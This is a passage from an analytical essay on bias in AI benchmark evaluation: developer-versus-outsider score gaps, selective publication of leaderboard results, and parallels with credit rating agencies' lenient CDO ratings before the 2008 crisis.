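| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But testing the models one at a time is a weak way to detect bias. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 1.96 × 2.7 = 5.3 points to be significant, so if a developer had inflated its score by five points, this test would have missed it more than half the time.

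Pooling the eight gaps is more informative. They add up to 5.3 points, so the mean is 5.3/8 = 0.66. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by eight:

√58.5 / 8 = 0.96

The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +2.5 points, so an average inflation of five points on this benchmark is very unlikely, but a small one is plausible. The pooled test has an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of about 2.8 × 0.96 = 2.7 points, or about five questions out of 198. It has less than a one in five chance of detecting a one-point bias.

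Epoch's standard errors are probably too large for comparing its scores with the developers'. They include chance variation from which questions are in the set, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so much of that variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The spread of the eight gaps gives a standard error of only 0.58.

Mistral's row also doesn't belong in this comparison, because Mistral had published no score and Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The other seven gaps average 1.14 points, and their spread gives a standard error of 0.38 and a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.1. This weakly suggests that developers' scores run about a point high, but the result depends on seven numbers and on dropping a row after the fact. Developers may also gain an extra point honestly, by knowing the best settings for their own models.

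The gap averages 1.1 points for Epoch's three clients among these developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) and 1.2 for the four others that reported their own scores. If Epoch had been generous to its clients, their gaps should have been smaller. Seven developers are far too few to settle the question, and some of the contracts may be more recent than the tests.

Another reason for caution is that close agreement on a well-known benchmark may come partly from outsiders' efforts to match a known score. Epoch AI explains elsewhere that companies hosting the same model can deliver quite different scores because of bugs, cut-off answers and wrong settings, so people who run benchmarks "have to experiment a lot, trying to replicate known scores". This is sensible engineering, but the known score is often the developer's. An outsider who gets a lower score will look for a bug, but has no reason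 to keep looking once the scores match. It is unclear how much this affected the eight models.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue at the research fellowship programme SPAR, made a much larger comparison. It matched 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. The gap was about the same for American and Chinese developers.

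The quality of the matching is a serious concern because sources use different names for the same model, and one model can have several versions and reasoning settings. SPAR's *How We Built This* says that a language model grouped the names and that a single model did the verifying. If this process matched a developer's score at the highest reasoning effort with an outsider's score at an ordinary setting, the pair would show a gap even though both scores were correct. SPAR says the 194 pairs passed a check on methods, but its grading scheme discards only pairs with a different model or benchmark and keeps those with explicitly different methods in a bottom tier.

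The project's own audit found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of versions and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. SPAR also presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical, although the average gap is 25 times as large. Donahue gives slightly different counts of models and benchmarks in another description of the project. The 5.0 figure therefore deserves much less confidence than its narrow interval suggests, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

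If the pairs were independent, an interval that narrow from 194 pairs would mean that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Differences in method would scatter the gaps that widely, but a uniform habit of adding five points would not. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another agent test because of how the evaluator's software connected to MiniMax's model.

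This may be why the two studies differ. GPQA is multiple-choice, so the harness has little effect. In Epoch's trial of several prompts and settings, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the noise. Benchmarks where the harness matters more should produce larger gaps even if everyone is honest. They also give a developer more room to favour itself, so the larger gap could also reflect bias. The five-point gap probably comes from a mix of better settings, poorly matched pairs and some bias, and the pairs don't show how much each contributes.

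Both studies would also miss cases where a developer trained its model on a benchmark's questions, because an outsider who ran the same benchmark would get the same inflated score. And since both mostly cover benchmarks on which developers want high scores, their results can't be used to judge leniency on tests of how dangerous a model is.

### An unpaid evaluator with interests of its own

The US government's CAISI takes no fee from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose V4 Pro model it evaluated in April (CAISI, 2026). CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own test results as showing that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but in its own tests it found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

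DeepSeek reported a larger gap than two months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes its technical paper as saying that V4 trails the best models by roughly three to six months. Measured against that statement, the disagreement shrinks from six months to between two and five, which weakens the case that DeepSeek exaggerated.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests, since the two sides agreed on the tests they both ran. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, where V4 got 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 91%. V4 fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited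 its model, but CAISI also had to choose its tests, and it built some of them.

CAISI has an interest in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promised to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI" in NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 tests of earlier DeepSeek models. An American agency with that mission might prefer a Chinese model to look weak. If the unpaid evaluator shifts its results against the developer by u points, the gap between the paid and unpaid results becomes bF + u, and someone who assumes that the unpaid evaluator is neutral will blame the developer for all of it. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage.

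CAISI's estimate of eight months is still worth taking seriously, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and ran the model on its own servers. The estimate is also close to that of Epoch AI, an organization outside government, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's estimate looks reasonable, though it comes from an interested party, and its report is weak evidence that DeepSeek's own scores were biased.

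### When access looks like bias

Bonsall's argument about bond ratings has a close parallel in AI. An evaluator on good terms with a developer may get a newer version of the model, advice on settings, or access to the model's private reasoning, and any of these can change the result.

In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, had written for them. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. An outsider who didn't know about the prompt could have reported a gap as large as SPAR's average and suspected Z.ai of inflating its results. Z.ai had published the prompt, but developers do not publish everything that helps their models score well.

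Paid and unpaid evaluators can also reach different results without bias if they test different versions of a model. The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version, which did better on hacking tests and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. If a paid evaluator had tested the newer version and an unpaid one only the older, their reports would have differed considerably.

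On a capability test, poor access makes the unpaid evaluator look harsh and the developer look dishonest. It has the opposite effect on a danger test, where the unpaid evaluator looks lenient, and this can hide a real bias in the paid evaluator's result. Suppose a model would succeed in 50% of attacks. A paid evaluator with full access measures this correctly but lowers the figure to 45%. An unpaid evaluator tests an older version and honestly reports 35%. If the score is the percentage of attacks that failed, the paid result is 55 and the unpaid result is 65. The paid evaluator looks 10 points stricter, although it was the only one that was biased.

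A fair comparison needs both evaluators to have the same model version, settings and information. Models with downloadable weights come closest to allowing this, which is one reason CAISI's reports on Chinese models are so detailed.

### Paid and unpaid third parties on the same model

A comparison that matched the credit rating studies would need two outside evaluators, one paid and one unpaid, that tested the same model for the same property. Hardly any public cases come close.

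The best candidate for this comparison is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its system card reports that three outside organizations tested its ability to carry out cyber attacks: CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and Irregular, a security company that works alongside AI developers. Irregular found that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and that its average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. In the UK institute's tests, the model solved 90.5% of expert-level tasks when given five attempts at each, up from 71.4%, with wide margins of error. CAISI also recorded higher test scores than for earlier GPT models, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried the model themselves.

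Nothing here suggests that Irregular, the company, was more lenient than the governments. It concluded that GPT-5.5 might remove some of the bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, which is if anything more worrying than CAISI's view. But each organization used its own tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. It is also unclear from the card's sections on these tests whether Irregular received a fee.

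The tests were not fully independent either. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Irregular helped build the UK institute's advanced hacking tasks, so the two could share a design mistake. The same article gives the institute's results for GPT-5.5 as a 71.4% success rate on expert tasks and two complete takeovers of a simulated company network in ten attempts. OpenAI's card gives the institute's results as 66.7% for single attempts and one takeover in ten. Further runs or a later version of the model might explain the change. Still, the two success rates, both from one unpaid evaluator, differ by nearly as much as SPAR's average gap between developers and outsiders.

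Other pairs are scarce partly because developers publish little outside testing. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. This comparison requires at least two such evaluations of the same property of the same model.

OpenAI's external testing may allow a better comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that the payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. If those who accepted payment and those who declined it ran the same test on the same version of a model, both would have much the same access and review, and the main difference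 would be the money. The post doesn't name the assessors who declined. Even if it did, the comparison would be flawed, because an organization that turns down money on principle may also be stricter in its testing.

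## When developers choose which results are published

OpenAI approves what its outside assessors publish, so the public might see only some of their results. If a developer publishes only the most flattering results, the evaluators' random errors don't average out, and honest evaluators can look as if they were paid to favor the developer.

### How far the best result overstates the truth

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model that are in fact equally good, and the noise in each score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will then exceed the truth, on average, by

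E(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Any of the N draws could be the highest, which gives the factor N, and the other N − 1 must all fall below it, which gives the power. This is a special case of an integral in Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, and a computer can evaluate it numerically.

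| Results to choose from (N) | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations | Common approximation, √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |

The approximation in the last column is an upper bound, 31% too high for 20 draws and 75% too high for three. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives a correction term that lowers the figure for 20 draws to 1.94.

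Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that all deserve 1,400 points on a leaderboard, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1,400 + 1.87 × 10 = 1,419 on average. If a rival submits a single model that deserves 1,410, the developer's top-scoring version will usually rank above it despite being weaker. Even three versions would give an average highest score of 1,408, so a developer gets nearly half the benefit of 20 attempts from the first three. On a danger test, where the developer would prefer a low score, choosing the lowest result biases the score downwards in the same way.

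The calculation assumes that the noise in one version's score is independent of the noise in another's. On a fixed set of questions it isn't, because closely related models tend to get the same questions right. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a typical correlation of 0.46 in one family of models. At that value, the best of 27 versions would score 2.00 × √0.54 = 1.47 standard deviations too high, about the same as the best of nine independent ones.

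The top score on a leaderboard can be inflated even when nobody hides any results, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*, using results for 173 entries on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which was probably about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Leads this small are equally poor evidence of progress and of a conflict of interest.

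### Shopping and catering in the ratings market

Bond issuers could select their ratings too. Before the reforms that followed the crisis, an underwriter (the bank that assembled and sold a CDO) could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep the agency's assessment secret. A former Moody's manager, Eric Kolchinsky, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he once managed to refuse a particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

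*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined whether choices like this banker's explained the CDO ratings or whether the agencies had loosened their standards. With rating shopping alone, the agencies keep to their standards. In rating catering, an agency loosens its standards to match a more lenient rival because it would otherwise lose the business.

If issuers shop for ratings, CDOs with two AAA ratings should do better than CDOs with one, because a deal with one rating may have failed to get the other. Suppose half of all deals are bad, each agency gives AAA to 90% of the good deals and 20% of the bad ones, and the agencies' mistakes are independent. Among deals with two AAA ratings, the bad share is 0.04/(0.81 + 0.04), or about 5%. Among deals with only one, it is 0.32/(0.18 + 0.32), or 64%. If agencies cater to issuers, the second rating adds little information,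 so deals with two ratings should do no better.

Investors seem to have believed that issuers shopped for ratings, since they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches with one rating. But Griffin and colleagues followed 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that deals with one rating did better. The odds of an S&P downgrade were about half as high when S&P had rated a deal without Moody's as when both had rated it. The odds of an event of default, a formal notice that a deal has broken its terms, were 0.28 times as high for deals that only one of the two agencies had rated.

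This result has some weaknesses. Only 11% of the deals had a single rating. Moody's was no less likely to downgrade deals it had rated without S&P once Griffin and colleagues adjusted for the interest rate investors had demanded. The advantage of single ratings came mainly from the last few years before the crash.

The second test used 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' model inputs. The agencies' assumptions about default correlation differed by 57% on average, yet in the wider market their AAA ratings almost always matched. The agencies reached matching ratings by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model supported an AAA tranche 10 percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P added about seven points to its own model's figure. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5 points.

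Larger additions predicted later downgrades, which they shouldn't have if the agencies had good reasons for making them. When S&P's addition was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a more severe downgrade by June 2010 were 93% higher. Moody's additions also predicted downgrades, though less strongly. This is good evidence of catering, because agencies that kept to their standards would have had no reason to make additions that moved with a competitor's model.

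The evidence isn't conclusive, because S&P's adjustments also followed Moody's when Moody's model was the stricter one, which competitive pressure doesn't directly explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that underwriters sized their tranches to suit Moody's model, but S&P may have been using information that its own model left out. They also point out that catering depends on shopping, since an agency has a reason to give in to a client only if the client can go elsewhere.

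Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite pattern for single ratings, especially where the only rating came from S&P. But they studied the securities inside CDOs, not the CDOs' own tranches, and their data stopped in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Shopping may have been common for the mortgage bonds that went into CDOs, and catering for the CDOs themselves. The evidence from the 716 CDOs deserves more weight than either comparison of single and double ratings, because both agencies had rated every deal, so the result doesn't depend on guessing why a rating was missing.

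### Private testing before Llama 4

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking of models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several anonymous versions of an unreleased model there and publish only one score. In data collected from January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

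LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena had commercial reasons to defend its ranking.

They disagreed most sharply about how much private testing helps. A summary of the study's simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. By the table above, these figures imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so they can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objected that the variance was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes came in.

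A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical variants. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into points, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants would then score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

Real variants are not identical, however. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between choosing a variant that is truly better, which it considers part of a benchmark's job, and choosing one that was lucky. If the variants' true scores have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation n, both normally distributed, then:

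- apparent gain over the average variant = E(N) × √(s² + n²)
- share of the gain due to luck = n²/(s² + n²)

If a developer tests 20 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 10, the best variant appears 26 points better than average, and 13 of those points are luck. If the standard deviation is 20 for true scores and 5 for noise, the apparent gain is 38 points, but only about two are luck. A large gain from private testing can therefore come with only a small bias in the score.

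Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by keeping the better score. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so choosing the higher of two such scores would gain 0.56 × 11, or about six points, on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so some of that difference was probably real.

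Luck explains little of what went wrong with Llama 4. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version reached second place, and users then noticed that the released model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to people (quoted in Willison, 2025). More votes would have made that version's score more precise, but the score still would not have applied to the model people could download. LeCun's remark about using different models for different benchmarks fits this account.

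The leaderboard's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, address both problems. A score from private testing stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Developers can still test several variants and withdraw them, and only the developer receives the results for unreleased variants.

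### Choosing the prompts and the benchmarks

Developers can also choose how to run a test. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find other texts with a similar meaning, and many accept a short instruction, or prompt, that describes the task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, ran six embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 plausible prompts for each dataset. For most of the models, the reported scores were above the median score across those prompts.

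Very little selection is needed to produce this pattern. A developer who tries three prompts at random and keeps the best will land above the median 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that this need not be intentional, because a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. The pattern may also have an innocent explanation. If a developer trained its model with a standard prompt, that prompt should work better than an outsider's, and users can copy it.

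Some of the reported scores were too low. On a dataset of tweets, for example, the BGE models did much worse with their default prompt than with most of the alternatives. The six models were small, and language models wrote the test prompts, so the finding may not apply to large chatbots. But the choice of prompt can affect a ranking. One BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompts and its rivals kept their defaults.

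A developer has even more freedom in deciding which benchmarks to mention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it created itself.

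The effect can be large even when every score is accurate. Suppose a model and its rival have the same average score over 20 benchmarks, but the differences between them on individual benchmarks have a standard deviation of four points. The model's five most favourable differences will average about 1.21 standard deviations, so an announcement that includes only those five will show it leading by about 4.9 points. If the differences reflect real strengths and weaknesses, an outsider who reruns the five tests will find the same lead. Close agreement between developers' and outsiders' scores therefore can't rule out this kind of selection.

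A missing score doesn't prove that the model did badly, though. The benchmark may be newer than the model or test something the model was never meant to do. Baack and colleagues also counted only what announcements mentioned, and a system card may contain many more results.

### Telling selection from a biased evaluator

The most useful evidence is the full set of results, including any the developer didn't publish. Suppose an evaluator tests each model three times, and the noise in each test has a standard deviation of four points. The developer then publishes either the best of the three results or one picked at random. The table shows the average leniency in points.

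| Situation | Published results | Unpublished results | All results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluator, developer publishes the best | +3.4 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Evaluator biased by 3.4 points, developer picks at random | +3.4 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Evaluator biased by 2 points, developer publishes the best | +5.4 | +0.3 | +2 |

The published results look the same in the first two situations, and in the third, the unpublished results alone make a biased evaluator look almost honest. Only the average over everything the evaluator produced gives its bias in all three. Calculating leniency requires some knowledge of the truth, but even without that knowledge, a large gap between published and unpublished results is a sign of selection.

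Arena holds such records for the variants it tests, and Singh and colleagues recommend that it publish every score. Disclosing just the number of attempts would help, because readers could then subtract about E(N) standard errors from the best score, or less if the variants' noise is correlated or their true quality differs. If that number is secret, Yang and Chen's method calculates how many hidden variants there could be with a lead still statistically significant. They applied it to 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were too small to be significant even with no hidden variants.

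Another approach is to compare evaluators only on models that all of them tested, but published results allow few such comparisons. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, but these covered only 10.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. For 14 benchmarks covered by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the figure was 64.2%. The list of models also has to be fixed in advance, because models with several published evaluations may be the ones that did well in all of them, just as a CDO kept two AAA ratings only if both agencies had satisfied the underwriter.

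If the old records are unavailable, someone can test the chosen model again. A lucky score should move closer to the model's true score on new questions or new votes, while a biased evaluator would probably be just as lenient the second time. Xu and colleagues checked their estimates in a similar way, ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Comparing tests of different sizes can also help, since four times as many independent questions should halve the inflation due to luck but leave an evaluator's bias unchanged. Neither check detects a developer that highlights only its model's real strengths.

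If all of an evaluator's results are lenient, selective publication can't fully explain the leniency, but the developer's freedom to choose may still be the cause. A rating agency that caters to its clients is biased in everything it produces because those clients could take their business elsewhere. Publishing all of its ratings would reveal the leniency, but the agency would still have the same reason to be lenient.

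## Departures from the evaluator's stated method

An agency that favors its clients has to change the answer its own method gives into the one the client wants. If it has published the method, outsiders can sometimes measure that change by subtracting the method's answer from the agency's final one, then examine the differences across many cases.

Rating agencies said openly that committees had the final say over their ratings. Changes a committee makes through sound judgement should make results more accurate, and should lower results about as often as they raise them unless the method is known to be too strict. Changes made as favours to the client should make results less accurate and should mostly raise them, especially where the method's result is bad for the client.

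### What S&P added to its model's answer

The model case is Griffin and Tang's study of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They did not name the credit rating agency, but Griffin and colleagues later identified it as S&P.

To size the AAA tranche, the agency's model started from the highest chance of default that the agency would tolerate in an AAA security, which at Fitch, for example, was 0.08% over seven years. It then simulated losses on the pool of debts many times and found the loss that the pool would exceed with only that probability. If that loss was 30%, the safest 70% of the CDO could be AAA. Issuers wanted this share to be large because investors accept the lowest interest rate on AAA securities.

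On average, the model supported an AAA share of 63.4%, and the agency gave 75.5%. Most of the adjustments (84%) were upward. The size of an adjustment depended heavily on the model's result.

| CDOs, grouped by the model's AAA share | Model's AAA share | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| All | 63.4% | +12.1 points | 75.5% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

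These figures come from the 2009 draft of the study. In the abstract of the version published in 2012, Griffin and Tang leave out the averages but report the same pattern, with the largest adjustments where the model supported the least AAA.

The table looks like generosity to the clients who needed it most, but an honest committee could have produced part of the pattern. If it thought the model exaggerated the differences between deals, it would have pulled every figure towards the average. The model's figures for the lowest and highest fifths are 42.7 points apart and the actual figures 15.9 points apart, so the agency kept about 37% of the difference. A committee that did this and nothing else would have arrived at:

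- lowest fifth: 63.4 − 0.37 × 20.8 = 55.7%
- highest fifth: 63.4 + 0.37 × 21.9 = 71.5%

The actual figures are about 14 points higher in both groups. Distrust of the model can therefore explain why the riskiest deals gained the most, but not why the safest deals lost nothing.

The committee might also have believed that the model was too strict in general, or have known something that the model left out. Griffin and Tang tested the reasons that agencies usually give for adjustments, such as an experienced manager, insurance and a reserve of ready cash. These explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in adjustments after accounting for the model's output and the deal's surplus of assets over debts. Deals with a larger surplus got smaller adjustments, although the extra protection should have justified larger ones. In the 408 deals where Griffin and Tang could check, a separate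 analysis of each deal's cash flows didn't explain the adjustments either. They concede that some factor they did not measure could still be responsible.

The later downgrades are harder to explain as good judgement. AAA tranches with larger adjustments tended to have more severe downgrades, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO, its year and its other features. Their estimate implies that each extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about 21%. The model had evidently separated risky deals from safe ones better than the committee had.

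An overconfident committee that wasn't thinking about the client could have made the same mistake. The better evidence that S&P was favouring clients is still that its additions tended to be larger when Moody's model was more lenient.

The adjustments also can't explain the worst of the collapse. They averaged 8.1 points for CDOs of asset-backed securities, which were mostly mortgage bonds, and 16.0 points for CDOs of corporate loans. Yet by July 2009, the agency had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches in the mortgage group and 30.0% of those in the loan group. A shared mistake about mortgages remains the likelier cause of that difference.

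### A looser standard for AAA

Griffin and Tang found another departure in one of the model's inputs, the tolerated chance of default, for which the agency had published a figure for each rating. They report that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA. For CDOs issued after that, compliance was above 90% at every rating level. The published standard had been the same since at least 2002, and they found no announcement of any change. The agency kept using the old figures in its follow-up reports on older CDOs, so for a time it had two standards for the same rating.

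The looser standard added 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, much less than the adjustments did. Together, the two departures left the average AAA tranche with the protection of a BBB tranche.

It is less clear that the looser standard was a favour to the client. The agency was stricter than its published figures at BBB and below, although about 95% of the rated money was in higher tranches. The departure was also nearly identical from deal to deal, so it could have come from one wrong table in the software. A single wrong table has an even chance of favouring the client by accident, so it is much weaker evidence of bias than hundreds of separate decisions that all favour the client.

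Moody's also used a looser standard than the one it published, and in its case internal records show why. The Department of Justice's *Annex 1* to Moody's settlement with the US government is an agreed statement of facts. Moody's published a limit on expected loss for each rating. In April 2004 a committee allowed analysts to rate the Aaa tranches of some CDOs against the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and Aa1, the next rating down. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If the Aa1 limit were ten times the Aaa limit, for example, the new limit would be √10, or about 3.2, times the published Aaa limit.

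The committee's minutes give both an honest and a commercial reason for loosening the Aaa limit. They call the limit "extraordinarily conservative" compared with the history of corporate defaults, and also "a serious business issue". A memo the month before had warned that Moody's might not be able to compete. The committee decided against a formal announcement. Moody's built the new limit into software that anyone could use, but users would not readily have noticed it. By 2005 many issuers knew about the looser limit, but Moody's published nothing about it for the wider market.

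Moody's later conduct makes the honest reason less convincing. A team spent two years reviewing the published limits and then proposed changes, but the committee rejected them. The committee then let analysts keep using the geometric mean, or an even more lenient average. In May 2007, Moody's began to allow for the looser standard when a CDO it was rating contained Aaa tranches of other CDOs, treating those ratings as weaker than the published standard implied. Investors still had no notice of the looser standard. The effect on each rating was small. When Moody's removed the looser limit from its software in 2010, it said that results at the Aaa level had become about half a notch stricter, a notch being one step on the rating scale.

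An outsider with only the ratings would have seen both agencies loosen their standards at the top of the scale in much the same way, uniformly and without announcement. The minutes make a commercial motive clear at Moody's, but without similar records for S&P, its looser standard could still be an error.

### Two departments with the same model

Sometimes an agency recomputes its own results. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the assumptions of two S&P departments that used the same model. The ratings department assigned the original ratings and dealt with the banks. The surveillance department monitored the CDOs afterwards and had less reason to please the banks. The study covers 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

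Surveillance analysts assumed about 15% more correlation between defaults than the ratings department had. In 36.8% of CDOs, they judged the debts in the pool to be at least a notch worse than the ratings department had, and in 9.9% at least a notch better. The loss that an AAA tranche had to withstand rose by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 32.5%. CDOs with larger increases in assumed correlation later had worse downgrades, so the surveillance department seems to have been closer to the truth.

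This is a cleaner comparison than one between rival agencies, because the model is the same and its errors cancel. Its main weakness is the time between the two reports, when a manager could have bought worse debts. The difference in the quality of the debts was larger when more time had passed. But both differences also appeared in pools that were already complete when rated, and in the years before the mortgage market deteriorated, so changes in the pools probably account for only some of the gap.

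The gap is also small compared with the 12.1 points that S&P added after running its model. Most of the leniency came at the last step, where the committee had the most freedom.

With the surveillance figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed S&P's test for that rating. Griffin and Tang confirmed that S&P had not downgraded these tranches before the first surveillance report, and they suggest that S&P ignored the warning. Their check shows only that the tranches were still rated AAA when that report came out, so it is weak evidence about what S&P did next.

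The Department of Justice's *Annex 1* to S&P's settlement describes a clearer case, involving mortgage bonds. In February 2007, surveillance staff recommended a public warning on tranches from about 30 deals. A committee that included staff from the department rating new bonds then issued one on 18 tranches from 11 deals. The head of surveillance wrote that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives blocked downgrades because they feared harm to the ratings business.

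### Moody's coding error and what followed

An honest mistake can stop being honest once the evaluator knows about it. Moody's had this problem with constant proportion debt obligations, or CPDOs, which sold insurance against corporate defaults and used leverage to offer investors a high fixed return. CPDOs were new in 2006, so Moody's had to write a model for them. In January 2007, an analyst in New York was investigating why the model disagreed with an investment bank's and found a coding error. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for 11 of the 12 CPDOs Moody's had rated. The SEC (2010) describes it as inadvertent.

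All 11 mistakes favoured the issuers. If the mistakes had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of this would have been 1 in 2,048. But one bug caused them all, so the probability was 1 in 2, and their direction is almost no evidence of a motive. Anyone who counts lenient results therefore needs to know how many separate decisions produced them.

Moody's corrected the code in February 2007 but did not change the ratings. In an email that January, a committee member had written that the risk to the firm's reputation was so important that it might be better to accept more lenient assumptions than to hint at a bug. In April the committee voted against downgrades. According to the SEC, the committee considered bad press, the effect on investors and its wish not to confirm a competitor's criticism. Moody's rules allowed it to consider only analytical factors relevant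 to a rating.

When the committee began to downgrade the CPDOs in January 2008, it cited market conditions and did not mention the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error in May. Moody's then opened an investigation and dismissed three managers. International Business Times' *Moody's takes disciplinary action after CPDO ratings review* reports that in this investigation the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell found that committee members had not changed the rating methodology to hide the error, although some had considered inappropriate factors.

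Moody's original ratings were an honest error, but it then chose to keep them, mainly to protect its own reputation. A university group or government institute that took no fees could be just as reluctant to admit a bug in a widely read report. The handling of the error is therefore good evidence that self-interest affected Moody's ratings, but much weaker evidence that the issuers' fees did.

### Sorting departures in AI

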